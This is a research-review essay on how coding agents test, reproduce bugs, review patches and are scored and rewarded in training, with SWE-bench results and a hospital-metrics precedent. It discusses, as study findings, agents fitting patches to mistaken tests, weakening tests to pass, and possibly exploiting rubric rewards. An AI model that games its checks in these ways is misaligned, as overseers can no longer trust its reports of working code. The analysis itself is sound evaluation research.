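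A skill for the JavaScript testing tool Vitest raised GPT-5.4-mini's score by 41.3 points. Without the skill, this agent installed Vitest on only four of the ten tasks and submitted its work on the other six without running the project's tests. With the skill, it installed Vitest and ran the tests every time. The other three combinations already installed Vitest on nine or ten tasks without the skill, and adding it brought them no consistent benefit. Han and colleagues conclude that a skill's value depends on what it adds to the agent's existing habits. An instruction to test may likewise help mainly those models that don't already test their work.

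This could also explain why TDD has done better when agents write new programs. *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) reports higher average accuracy with every TDD method when the model MiniMax M3 built 20 web applications. Two TDD methods added 16.8 and 23.7 points with Anthropic's Sonnet, but the gains were inconsistent with Qwen3.5. *TDD-Agent* (2026) found that generating tests before code worked better than generating the code directly, and that letting the agent revise its tests helped further. Because these methods add tests and feedback as well as changing the order, the results can't show that the order caused the improvement. The human experiments that compared TDD with a waterfall approach have the same limitation.

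Prescribing one way of working may also have a drawback that doesn't show up in averages. Mohsin and colleagues gave the same model eight different sets of working instructions, one of which was strict TDD, and ran each on all 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. At least one of the eight attempts succeeded on 305 issues, more than any single set of instructions solved. Some of that gain would come from having eight attempts, but in separate runs with the standard instructions, eight attempts solved only about 240 issues. The two sets of runs used different sampling settings, so the gap is only a rough guide to the value of variety. It suggests that one approach works for some bugs and another works for others, so an agent trained to use the same approach every time could fail to fix some of them.

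## Reproducing the bug before fixing it

In Google's comparison of test order, the best indicators of a good repair were tests that failed on the old code and passed on the new. Many programmers go further and advise reproducing a bug before trying to fix it, and the rubrics from ByteDance and Microsoft reward agents for doing so. Studies of human debugging are compatible with this advice but don't test it. Agents given reproduction tests from a separate tool repaired more bugs in two experiments and slightly fewer in a third. The tests that agents write themselves often fail to reproduce the bug, and an agent that edits the code until such a test passes may still not have fixed the bug.

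### The argument and where it fails

The argument for reproducing a bug first has three premises. A reproduction confirms that the bug exists and isn't a user's mistake or something already fixed. It helps narrow down the cause, because the programmer can watch the failure happen, change one thing at a time and see what affects it. It also shows when the bug is gone, because the steps that used to fail now work. All three premises hold reasonably well for `kernS`, where one command triggers the crash every time.

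It is hard to tell when an intermittent bug is gone. Suppose a program crashes at random in 5% of runs. A programmer changes the code and then sees 20 runs without a crash. Even if the change did nothing, there was a 36% chance of seeing 20 clean runs (0.95²⁰). It would take 59 clean runs to bring the chance below 5%. For the same reason, 20 clean runs on the old code wouldn't show that the bug report was mistaken.

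A bug that depends on the user's environment can be hard to confirm. In *Asking users for steps to reproduce bugs, and other dumb ideas*, Hanov gives the example of someone who opens an application first thing in the morning, while the hard drive is busy and other programs are updating themselves. The programmer's computer may never be in that state. Hanov thinks refusing to fix a serious problem without steps to reproduce it is an excuse for laziness, but this is one programmer's opinion, given without data.

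Reproducing an obvious bug may not help narrow down its cause. The `kernS` error message names the variable that had no value, so a programmer could find the fault by reading the function. Running the user's example would still help check the repair, but the programmer could do that afterwards.

Programmers sometimes need to know something about a bug's cause before they can reproduce it. *Agentic Bug Reproduction for Effective Automated Program Repair at Google* (Cheng, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason why bug reports seldom include a test. In *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability* (Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote 30 tests for each of 50 issues. Telling it which code was probably relevant raised the number of tests that reproduced the bug from 614 to 697 out of 1,500. It may therefore work better to look for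 suspicious code first, reproduce the bug, and then examine the code more closely.

### What studies of programmers show

Most of the evidence on human programmers comes from watching them or asking them about their work. *What we can learn from how programmers debug their code* (2021) describes an earlier study of eight programmers, all of whom formed hypotheses about the bug and checked them. Reproducing the bug helps with such checks, but watching eight people can't show how much it helped.

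*A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice* (2026) reports that professionals observed working on real problems tended to learn just enough about the code to fix the bug. It also reports that developers in earlier interviews described using a scientific method, while developers who were observed relied on more specific strategies. Programmers' accounts of reproducing bugs may likewise differ from what they do.

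Böhme and colleagues came closer to an experiment. According to the summary in *Theory of Troubleshooting* (2026), they asked developers to locate, explain and repair real bugs, and the developers gave essentially the same explanation for each bug. But every developer received a test that failed because of the bug, so the study can't show how they would have done without one.

Bug reports usually don't include a test that reproduces the bug. Cheng and colleagues cite a study that found one in only 4% of the reports in a well-known collection of Java bugs. At Google, reporters aren't expected to supply a test, and developers normally write it alongside the fix. *REAgent* (Kuang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that more than 70% of issues lack essential elements such as steps to reproduce the problem or a way to check the repair.

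Developers close some reports because they can't reproduce the bug. *Works for me! characterizing non-reproducible bug reports* (2014) covers about 32,000 such reports from one company and five open-source projects. They made up about 17% of all reports, and developers later marked about 3% of them as fixed, so at least some described real bugs. *Works for me! cannot reproduce* (2022) examines 576 reports from the Firefox browser and the Eclipse programming software and identifies 11 factors that can make a bug hard to reproduce. The low rate of later fixes doesn't prove that developers must reproduce a bug to fix it, because they usually stop working on a report once they close it, and some of the reports may not have described a bug.

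None of these studies compared programmers assigned to reproduce a bug first with programmers assigned to start on the fix, so they can't show whether reproducing a bug leads to better repairs or saves more time than it takes.

### Giving agents a reproduction test

Cheng and colleagues built an agent that only writes reproduction tests and ran it 20 times on each of 80 bugs reported inside Google. For 23 of the bugs, it wrote at least one test that failed on the old code and passed with the human fix. They then gave Passerine, Google's repair agent, one of these tests for each of the 23 bugs and let it decide whether to use it. In 20 attempts per bug, Passerine fixed 17 of the 23 at least once, compared with 13 without the tests. It also needed fewer steps on average with the tests.

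This is close to the best case for supplied tests, because the researchers needed the human fix to identify the valid ones. The other 57 bugs had no valid test, and an invalid one might have misled the agent. Passerine fixed six bugs it had previously missed but failed on two it had previously fixed, so chance probably played some part.

In *ReProAgent*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used two public benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and the 300-issue SWE-bench Lite. Their tool locates the likely fault, works out a cause, plans a test, then writes and revises it. They also built a simple repair loop in which a model writes a patch, runs the supplied test and tries again if the test fails, for up to five rounds. Successful repairs rose from 99 without tests to 120 with them on Lite, and from 194 to 226 on Verified. But the version without tests had no feedback to prompt another attempt, so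 the extra rounds could explain part of the gain.

The gains were smaller when Zhang and colleagues added the tests to two existing systems. They put the test in the instructions for SWE-agent, which lets a model explore a project freely. Agentless, which takes the model through fixed stages, used the test to filter patches it had already written, so it benefited from the tests without reproducing the bug before fixing it.

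*SWE-Doctor* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three specialised test-writing tools with a stronger model, GPT-5.4. Each tool replaced the step in which mini-SWE-agent tries to reproduce a bug before editing the code. The agent fixed slightly fewer bugs with each tool than with its own reproduction step.

| Repair system | Issues | Repairs without supplied tests | Repairs with supplied tests |
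|---|---|---|---|
| Passerine, bugs with a valid test | 23 | 13 | 17 |
| Simple loop, SWE-bench Lite | 300 | 99 | 120 |
| Simple loop, SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 194 | 226 |
| SWE-agent, SWE-bench Lite | 300 | 143 | 153 |
| SWE-agent, SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 317 | 327 |
| Agentless, SWE-bench Lite | 300 | 93 | 100 |
| Agentless, SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 188 | 201 |
| mini-SWE-agent, sample of SWE-bench Verified | 100 | 74 | 71, 71 and 73 |

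The drops in the last row are small enough that they could be due to chance. That experiment also compares sources of tests, because mini-SWE-agent wrote its own when none was supplied. It is evidence against replacing a capable agent's reproductions with another tool's, but it doesn't show what would happen if the agent stopped reproducing bugs.

All the bugs in the table came with a hidden test that reproduces them. Bugs that appear at random or only on one user's computer rarely have such a test, so the experiments mostly leave out the bugs for which the advice to reproduce first is weakest.

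### Learning from the failure

Guo and colleagues found that some valid tests led to incomplete fixes. In one issue, Django's admin pages displayed Chinese text in a data field as codes such as `\u4e2d`. The bug affected both the editing form and the read-only page, but the generated test checked only the form. The agent fixed the form, saw the test pass and submitted its patch, so the read-only page still showed the codes.

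Their own system, SWE-Doctor, writes a separate test for each behaviour that the issue asks for. It runs each test in a debugger, which pauses a program so that its values can be inspected, and gives the repair agent a record of where the failure seems to start. On 107 bugs from SWE-bench Pro, it resolved an average of 59.4% across five models, compared with 50.5% for mini-SWE-agent. On SWE-bench Verified, an easier benchmark, the gain was only 2.0 percentage points, at nearly twice the cost.

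Guo and colleagues also removed the debugging stage on 50 issues from SWE-bench Pro, which lowered the resolve rate from 56% to 48%. The debugger made no difference when the tests were valid, but among issues with invalid tests, the agent resolved 53.1% with the debugger and 40.6% without it. Watching the program fail may therefore help an agent find the cause even when the test expects the wrong result. The difference is only four issues, though, so the finding needs to be checked in a larger experiment.

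Thinking about the expected result also seems to help agents fix bugs. *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026) introduces DeskCheck, a system that makes agents reason through what the code does at each stage of a repair. On a subset of SWE-bench Pro, requiring the agent to reason about inputs and expected outputs before writing tests raised the resolve rate from 61% to 68%. The agent wrote and ran tests in both versions, so the gain probably came from choosing better things to test.

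### Reproductions that miss the bug

An agent can write a reproduction script that fails to reproduce the bug. Ceka and colleagues examined attempts at SWE-bench Verified issues by SWE-agent and Agentless, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both now old models. The agents wrote a script for between 82% and 99% of the issues, but the scripts triggered the bug on only 41% to 57%. These reproduction rates may be too high, because they rely on messages in the agents' own logs, such as "Issue reproduced".

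Specialised tools do better on public benchmarks. e-Otter++, described in *Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection* (2025), wrote valid tests for 63.0% of 449 issues from SWE-bench Verified. ReProAgent reached 70.3% on a similar set. The 28% at Google suggests that results on well-known Python projects may not carry over to a company's private code in several languages.

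Much of ReProAgent's success depends on what it does after a test fails. A model checks whether the test matches the issue, whether it failed because of the behaviour being tested rather than, for example, a missing package, and whether the failure resembles the one in the report. If any answer is no, the agent revises the test. When Zhang and colleagues removed this review and the resulting revisions, the share of issues with a valid test fell from 60.1% to 22.9% on SWE-bench Verified. They used a weaker model for this comparison, which is why 60.1% is below the 70.3% figure.

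### A mistaken reproduction and the fix that satisfies it

An agent's misunderstanding shows how a reproduction could go wrong. When Django sends a file to a browser, it labels the file with its type. It calls a standard Python function, `mimetypes.guess_type`, to find out how the file is compressed, then looks up the result in a short table. One issue called for the label `application/x-compress` on files whose names end in `.Z`. Kuang and colleagues report that an agent assumed the function's name for this compression was "Z". It is "compress", so the agent's patch was wrong.

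The agent really did make this mistaken assumption. Suppose it had also written a reproduction test based on it. The test would replace `guess_type` with a stand-in that always returns "Z", then check that Django chooses the label `application/x-compress`.

1. The agent runs the test on the old code. The table has no entry for "Z", so Django chooses the wrong label and the test fails. The agent concludes that it has reproduced the bug.
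2. The agent adds an entry for "Z" to the table, and the test passes.
3. A user downloads a real `.Z` file. `guess_type` returns "compress", which still has no entry, so the label is still wrong.

The correct fix, an entry for "compress", would fail this test because the stand-in would still return "Z". A review like ReProAgent's might miss the mistake, since the test covers the right feature and fails with a wrong label, as the issue describes. The agent could have avoided the problem by testing a real file name without the stand-in.

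Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, measured how often a patch passes a generated test but fails the official ones. They combined patches from Agentless with tests from e-Otter++ on 449 issues. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the generated test, and 50 of those (21.8%) failed the official tests. With GPT-4o, 58 of 176 failed (33.0%). Agentless had written the patches without seeing the generated tests, so the failures don't come from an agent deliberately fitting its patch to them.

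They then let the models revise the patch or the test, for up to 15 rounds, whenever the two conflicted. With Claude, 22 more patches passed the generated test, but 14 of them failed the official tests. Of the other eight, one had been correct before the revision. The procedure also broke two other correct patches, for a net gain of five. In one example, the revised patch displayed the issue's sample data correctly but treated some unusual values as if the field were empty.

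Ceka and colleagues found the same problem when agents wrote both the patch and the reproduction. SWE-agent's patch passed the agent's own reproduction but failed the task on 17% to 26% of the issues for which it produced a patch. The rate for Agentless was 4% to 5%, partly because fewer of its patches passed its reproduction. These rates aren't directly comparable with Ahmed and colleagues' percentages, which cover only patches that passed the generated test.

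### Why the agent's own test is not independent evidence

The November 2026 review *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues) argues that a test no longer counts as unseen evidence once an agent has used it to revise a patch. This applies even if the agent sees only whether the test passed, because repeated results can still steer its edits. Passing the test at the end is then weaker evidence that the patch is correct.

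Writing more tests may not solve the problem. In the `.Z` example, the agent could write ten tests that all use the name "Z". Wu and colleagues also doubt that using a different model guarantees independence, since two models may have learned from the same sources or interpret the issue the same way.

Wu and colleagues point out that Ahmed and colleagues' result concerns one procedure for revising patches with tests, so it doesn't show that all such revision makes repairs worse. The review doesn't conclude that agents should stop revising patches this way. ReProAgent's repair loop also used repeated test results and repaired more issues overall.

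A valid test that reproduces the bug may still fail to distinguish good patches from bad ones. Wu and colleagues describe SWEPatchTest, a benchmark that runs generated tests on many candidate patches for each of 619 tasks. In the best configuration, the tests reproduced the bug on 59.29% of the tasks, but they also accepted every patch labelled correct and rejected every patch labelled incorrect on only 9.21% of the tasks. This standard is strict, since a single mistake fails a task, and the official tests that supply the labels can be wrong. Still, the gap is large enough that a designer shouldn't treat a valid reproduction as a complete test of the repair.

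### Rewarding an attempt, a valid test or its use

A rubric item such as "reproduced the bug" could reward an attempt, a valid reproduction, or good use of the result. Attempts are the easiest to score, because a judge can see in the trajectory whether the agent wrote and ran a script before editing the code. But Agentless wrote scripts for nearly every issue, so it would have earned almost full marks even though about half of the scripts failed to trigger the bug. If a bug is intermittent, a designer may only be able to fairly require a reasonable attempt. The criterion would then need to credit the agent for stopping at a sensible point.

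A program can check validity by running the reproduction on the old code and the reference patch, which would expose the mistaken `.Z` test without a judge model. The check would accept the Django test that covered only one of the two affected pages, unless the designer also ran that test on incomplete patches. It would reject some sound tests because they expect a different function name or error message from the one in the human fix. Valid tests may also do little to improve repairs. The three tools that Guo and colleagues tried wrote valid tests for 42 to 70 of the 100 issues, and on those issues the number of repairs changed by −1 to +2.

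Using the result well comes closest to the benefit claimed for reproduction, but it is the hardest of the three to score. A judge can see whether the agent reran the test after its edit, but can't easily tell whether the failure led it to the right code. SWE-Doctor enforces a minimum by rejecting any diagnosis from an agent that hasn't examined the program as it runs. A simpler option is to reward any patch that passes the agent's own reproduction, but the agent could earn that reward by fitting the patch to a mistaken test or by weakening the test. Sometimes the best response to a surprising result is to question the test, but a reward based only on a final pass would credit an agent that corrected its test no more than one that changed the code to match the mistake.

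## Code review as a practice and as a reward

An agent that misunderstands an issue may write a test with the same misunderstanding, as in the `.Z` example. Code review is the traditional safeguard against such mistakes, but studies of modern code review provide only weak evidence that it reduces defects in released software. They show more clearly that reviewers work on readability and learn more of the code. Models can review patches too, but in a recent experiment they accepted at least 45% of the wrong ones. Their scores still help choose between patches, and one learned score has also improved training.

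### From inspection meetings to quick approvals

In 1976, Michael Fagan set out a formal procedure called code inspection. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) lists its stages as planning, an overview, preparation, a meeting, corrections and a follow-up. At the meeting, the author and the reviewers examined the code together in one room.

Fairly good evidence shows that code inspections find defects. *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2014) describes Fagan's finding that small teams had fewer errors left to discover in testing, and a later finding that students' programs improved. But inspections were slow. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) cites an estimate that scheduling alone wasted 20% of the time an inspection took.

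Most organisations now use a lighter process. The author uploads a change to a review tool, and colleagues read it when they have time, comment on particular lines and approve it. An inspection of `kernS` would have brought several people together to read the function line by line, whereas a modern reviewer might look at the two changed lines between other tasks and approve them in a minute.

The evidence for inspections doesn't apply to modern review. Inspections may have worked because reviewers prepared, followed a checklist or had to discuss the code, and modern review requires none of these. Sadowski and colleagues quote an earlier study, which found that open-source review by email had little in common with inspections except the belief that colleagues will find defects.

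### What reviewers expect and what they write

Bacchelli and Bird compared the reasons Microsoft staff gave for reviewing code with the comments staff wrote in reviews. They observed and interviewed 17 employees, surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers, and classified 570 comments from 200 review discussions.

| Aim | Programmers who ranked it first | Share of review comments |
|---|---|---|
| Finding defects | 44% | 14% |
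| Improving the code without changing what it does | 39% | 29% |
| Passing on knowledge | 8% | 2% |

Most comments about defects concerned small errors of logic, such as a wrong condition. Only six of the 570 comments raised a high-level defect. Mika Mäntylä and Casper Lassenius had found a similar balance in 2009, when they classified the problems that reviewers found in industrial and student code. About three-quarters of those problems affected how easy the code was to understand and change, rather than what the program visibly did.

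These proportions don't measure the value of review. One comment that prevents a security hole may be worth more than fifty about variable names, and a reviewer can learn a lot from a change without commenting on it. The large share of comments about readability may partly reflect poor reviewing. Some developers Bacchelli and Bird interviewed complained that reviewers pick out formatting mistakes because they are easy to find, and miss the real problems.

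Bacchelli and Bird think reviewers find few deep defects because they often don't understand the change well enough. In the survey, 91% of programmers said unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said people who know a file give different feedback, mainly more detailed and insightful. This suggests that the choice of reviewer matters, as well as whether a review takes place.

### Do reviewed components have fewer defects?

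McIntosh and colleagues looked at whether code review affects the number of defects in released software. They studied two releases of Qt, a framework for building applications, and one release each of VTK and ITK, which process images. For each component (a directory of code), they counted the defects that developers fixed in the six months after release. They tested whether the share of reviewed changes helped explain this count after controlling for other factors, such as component size and earlier defects.

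A higher share of reviewed changes was associated with fewer defects in Qt 5.0 and VTK, but it didn't significantly help explain defects in Qt 5.1 or ITK. The counts also allow a simpler, unadjusted comparison of how many components had at least one defect after release.

| Release | Components with every change reviewed | Other components |
|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0 | 18% (222 of 1,201) | 23% (32 of 138) |
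| Qt 5.1 | 11% (131 of 1,175) | 35% (56 of 162) |
| VTK 5.10 | 13% (1 of 8) | 9% (14 of 162) |
| ITK 4.3 | 16% (20 of 125) | 4% (4 of 93) |

Fully reviewed components had significantly fewer defects only in Qt 5.1. But that is one of the releases where review coverage made no significant difference in the adjusted analysis, so the result depends on the method as well as the project.

Participation in reviews was more consistently linked to defects. Among fully reviewed components, those with more changes approved without discussion had more defects in all three releases that McIntosh and colleagues could test. They estimated that a typical Qt 5.0 component would have five additional defects if authors alone approved at least 84% of its changes. This estimate may be too high, because they rounded every positive prediction up to a whole number, so that 0.1 defects, for example, became one.

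*Do code review measures explain the incidence of post-release defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed the Qt data and added six releases of Google's Chrome browser. It compared statistical models with and without the review measures. Without them, the models explained at most two percentage points less of the variation in defects, and in four of the eight releases there was no difference. The measures that seemed important also changed between releases.

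Krutauz and colleagues then examined which measures were still associated after controlling for the others, and found no direct link between review and later defects. For example, changes without discussion were more common in files that already had many defects, so the earlier defects could explain both the lack of discussion and the new defects.

Based on these studies, a designer can't cite a reliable reduction in defects as the reason for rewarding review. Review may still prevent defects. Chrome's developers have to review every change, so the data contain almost no unreviewed code and compare thorough reviews with hasty ones. Adjusting for past defects could also hide some of the benefit of review, because those defects may depend partly on how well people reviewed the code at the time.

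### Google's reasons for reviewing code

The early employee who introduced code review at Google told Sadowski and colleagues that the main aims were to make developers write code that others could understand and to have more than one person know each part of the code. The employee regarded finding bugs as a welcome extra.

Sadowski and colleagues also analysed nine million reviewed changes from 2014 to 2016. The median change was 24 lines long, and half of the reviews finished in under four hours. More than three-quarters of the changes had only one reviewer. In a survey about recent changes, all 44 respondents agreed that review at Google is valuable, but only two said the comments on their change had found a bug.

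The records offer some support for the idea that review spreads knowledge. Developers had seen noticeably more files than they had edited, because they had also reviewed other people's changes. Those in their first year received more than twice as many comments per change as longer-serving colleagues, possibly because reviewers were teaching them. However, developers don't necessarily understand the files they open, and experienced developers may get fewer comments because they make fewer mistakes or because reviewers trust them more.

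Google strongly encourages small changes. Sadowski and colleagues cite earlier studies in which reviewers took longer over large changes and made fewer useful comments on them. This is the best evidence from human developers for rewarding small patches, as Orchard's fix-quality criterion does. It concerns reviewing, though, and doesn't show whether small patches are more often correct.

Google's records provide some direct evidence that code review spreads knowledge, one of its three aims. Reviewers clearly spend effort on readability, but none of these studies measured whether that made the code easier for later developers to change. Reviewers also find some defects, mostly simple ones, but review's effect on released software remains uncertain.

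### When no person writes or reads the change

When one model reviews another model's change, finding defects is still a sensible aim, and researchers can measure it directly. Readability still matters if people will maintain the code. If only agents will maintain it, a designer would have to find out what makes code easy for agents to change, which may differ from what human reviewers prefer.

Shared knowledge is the aim of code review most at risk when a model does the reviewing. A colleague who reviews the `kernS` repair may remember it when a similar crash appears next year. A model normally keeps information from one review to the next only if the surrounding system saves it, and the team learns nothing about a change that no one on it has read.

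*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) analyses discussions in which programmers complain that code written by a model has no human author who can explain its purpose. Reviewers have to work out what the code is meant to do before they can check whether it does it, and many find this slow and discouraging. These are opinions, not measurements, but they fit Bacchelli and Bird's finding that understanding the change is the hardest part of review. An agent could help by submitting a short, accurate explanation with its patch.

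### How many wrong patches do model reviewers catch?

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) asked three Claude models to review 90 patches that agents had written for Django issues. Every patch had passed the official tests in SWE-bench Verified. The researchers used stricter tests and their own checks to label 55 of the patches wrong and 35 correct. The models could read the project, run commands and write tests. Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before answering.

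| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted at low effort | Wrong patches accepted at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

The reviewers did better with more effort, and when they rejected a wrong patch, they usually named the fault that the stricter tests had exposed. But even at the best setting, they let through nearly half of the wrong patches. These patches were unusually difficult to judge because each had already passed the official tests, so the reviewers would probably catch more of the mistakes in ordinary patches.

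Even a low rate of rejecting correct patches matters when most patches are correct. Across all the settings, the reviewers rejected wrong patches in 205 of 495 reviews and correct ones in 27 of 315. Shen and colleagues calculate that the stricter tests reject 16.7% of agents' Django patches that pass the official ones. If those patches are counted as wrong, 1,000 patches that pass the official tests would include 167 wrong ones and 833 correct ones. At the average rates, reviewers would reject about 69 of the wrong patches and 71 of the correct ones. The share of accepted patches that are wrong would fall from 16.7% to about 11%, but if a designer turned each rejection into a penalty, about half the penalties would go to correct patches.

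The labels are open to dispute because, for 32 of the 55 patches labelled wrong, the issue may not require the behaviour that the stricter test checks. The main findings about effort no longer hold when those 32 patches are excluded. The lead author also works for a company that develops an AI tool for reviewing patches.

### Does review by the same model help?

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested different pairs of writer and reviewer on 116 programming-contest problems. The reviewer, which couldn't run code, read the problem and the draft, then submitted either the same program or a corrected one. The table gives the share of final programs that passed the hidden tests.

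| Writer | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed its own drafts, it corrected 21 of the 33 that had failed and broke six good ones. Claude corrected 26 of the same 33 and broke five, so review by a different model helped only slightly more. When Claude reviewed its own drafts, it fixed three and broke three, leaving no overall improvement. GPT-5.5 also fixed three of Claude's drafts but broke 13.

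A model can therefore find some of its own mistakes, but the experiment doesn't show that reviewing caused the improvement. The final pass rate depends mostly on which model wrote the last version, at about 90% to 91% for Claude and 83% to 85% for GPT-5.5. The reviewer may just have solved the problem again, starting from the draft. A control in which the model made a second attempt without seeing the draft would help separate the two explanations.

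Having GPT-5.5 write drafts and Claude review them cost $0.44 per problem in total, while Claude working alone cost $0.23 and passed slightly more often. The results may differ for repairs to large projects, where a reviewer can run tests and has to understand much more code.

### Agentic Rubrics: a review checklist for each issue

Shen's reviewers gave a pass or fail verdict. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) instead turned review into a numerical score. One agent explored the project and wrote a checklist for the issue, without seeing the reference patch or the hidden tests. A judge model then marked each item as met or not met, using only the issue, the checklist and the finished patch.

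The criteria come in four groups:

- File change: the edits are small, in the right place and sufficient.
- Specification alignment: the patch does what the issue asks.
- Integrity: the patch doesn't weaken tests or make broad unrelated changes.
- Runtime: the program should behave correctly when it runs.

Each criterion has a weight of 1, 2 or 3, and the score is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria. An invented checklist for `kernS`, applied to two patches, shows how the score combines correctness with preferences about the form of a patch. One patch adds a special case for the user's text. The other fixes the fault properly but also edits a second function and reformats part of the file.

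| Criterion | Weight | Special case | Untidy repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the right result for the user's text | 3 | Met | Met |
| Gives the right result for similar texts | 3 | Not met | Met |
| Changes only `kernS` | 2 | Met | Not met |
| Leaves unrelated lines alone | 1 | Met | Not met |
| Score | | 6/9 = 0.67 | 6/9 = 0.67 |

The two patches get the same score, although only one repairs the program.

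Raghavendra and colleagues tested the checklists by using them to choose one of 16 patches for each issue in SWE-bench Verified. Two small models wrote the patches. The table gives the resolve rate for the patches chosen with each method.

| Method of choosing | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to an agent's own fix | 35.0% | 49.6% |
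| A judge's direct estimate of correctness | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Agentic Rubrics | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The checklists worked best, and they used fewer resources than writing and running tests. Some of the benefit came from reading the project. When the model wrote a checklist from the issue alone, the resolve rate fell by 4.0 points for the first model and 1.4 for the second. For Qwen3-32B, the resulting rate is slightly below the one from the judge's direct estimate, so splitting the judgement into criteria may not help much unless the criteria draw on the project's code.

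### Correctness or reviewers' taste?

The checklist scores agree fairly closely with the hidden tests. In a random pair of one passing and one failing patch from Qwen3-32B's attempts, the passing patch scores higher about 89% of the time. Failing patches often lost marks for unnecessary edits, missed requirements and runtime problems, but still scored well on integrity. The integrity criteria therefore do little to identify a correct repair, though they may discourage cheating.

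A checklist is sometimes stricter than the tests for good reason. The plotting library Matplotlib could crash when saving a figure that contained a smaller inset plot. One patch avoided the crash by treating the inset as having no size, and it passed the hidden tests. The checklist required the inset to keep its position and size, so it penalised the patch for replacing the crash with a badly laid-out figure.

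The same checklist also required the agent, in two separate criteria, to set a particular variable in a particular function. Another checklist, for a Django issue, restricted the edit to 13 specific lines of a file. Such criteria describe the repair the checklist's author had in mind and may reject other correct repairs. Even the human reference patches met only about 82% of the weighted criteria on average, and they lost marks especially for the location and size of their changes.

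Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 examine cases in which a patch passed the tests but scored below 0.7. It judged 54% of the unmet criteria useful, mainly because they identified a missed cause or an unhandled case, and the other 46% redundant, too prescriptive or otherwise unhelpful. The useful category also includes criteria about unrelated edits and code in the wrong part of the project, which aren't purely about correctness. No people checked these labels, so the proportions are only a rough guide to how much of the disagreement comes from taste.

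All these results concern choosing between finished patches. Raghavendra and colleagues didn't use the scores to train an agent, and they point out that an agent trained that way might learn to exploit the checklist.

### SWE-RM: learning the score from test results

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) did use a reviewer's score in training. The scorer has no written criteria. It is a language model that reads a whole trajectory and answers whether the agent resolved the issue, and its score is the probability it gives to "yes" rather than "no". Shum and colleagues trained it on Qwen and Claude trajectories, which they had labelled by running tests. It can then score new attempts without running anything.

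When the scorer chose among 32 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Verified, it raised the resolve rate of Qwen3-Coder-Flash from 51.6% to 62.0% and that of Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6%. But a scorer that chose patches well didn't always work well as a training reward. Shum and colleagues compared two early scorers that improved selection almost equally, by 4.7 and 4.5 points. Training went smoothly with one but became unstable and collapsed with the other.

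To choose a patch, a scorer only has to put a good one at the top. In reinforcement learning, every attempt's score affects what the agent learns, so the scorer also has to separate good attempts from bad ones throughout the range. Its scores should also be well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the attempts scored 0.9 should succeed. The scorer that caused the collapse was worse at both separation and calibration. Agentic Rubrics could have the same problem, since its success at selection doesn't establish that it would work as a reward.

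For the main training experiment, Shum and colleagues combined the score *s*, which lies between 0 and 1, with the test result:

- *1 + s* if the patch passes the tests
- *s* if it fails them
- *s − 0.5* if the agent doesn't finish

A passing attempt therefore never gets a lower reward than a failing one, whatever their scores. The score mainly distinguishes attempts with the same test result, which an outcome reward treats alike.

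The combined reward reached a resolve rate of 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for test results alone. It also gained 1.5 to 2.5 points on four other benchmarks, so the improvement is less likely to be due to chance. The score alone did about as well as test results on those four, but a poorly calibrated scorer did much worse. On one benchmark of terminal work, for example, it reached 15.0%, compared with 30.0% for test results.

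SWE-RM's labels come from tests, so it avoids rewarding a habit just because a reviewer likes it. It may still learn to reward habits that merely accompany success. If Claude's attempts pass more often than Qwen's, for instance, the scorer could learn to favour Claude's style of working. It also inherits any faults in the tests, and its training gives no credit for a patch that is easy to read or teaches a colleague something. Agentic Rubrics does reward some qualities that reviewers want, such as small, focused edits, but its experiments measured success with hidden tests and did not check whether maintainers found the chosen patches easier to review.

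## A precedent in medicine: rewarding hospitals for fast antibiotics

American hospitals provide a completed case of a disputed practice being rewarded for years, which the coding experiments are too recent to offer. Between 2004 and 2011, national bodies scored hospitals on how quickly they gave antibiotics to patients with pneumonia, first within four hours of arrival and later within six. The rule was based on a correlation in medical records, and there is little evidence that it saved lives. At some hospitals, doctors diagnosed pneumonia less accurately after the rule was introduced, and some doctors reported giving antibiotics to people who they thought didn't have it. However, a national study found little sign of these harms, so it is unclear how widespread they were.

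### What the score counted

Two organisations scored hospitals and published the results: the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. According to CMS (2011), a 2003 law reduced a hospital's annual payment increase by 0.4 percentage points if it failed to report its data, and a 2005 law raised that reduction to 2.0 points. Medicare didn't cut payments for a low score, although some hospitals joined separate schemes that paid for performance.

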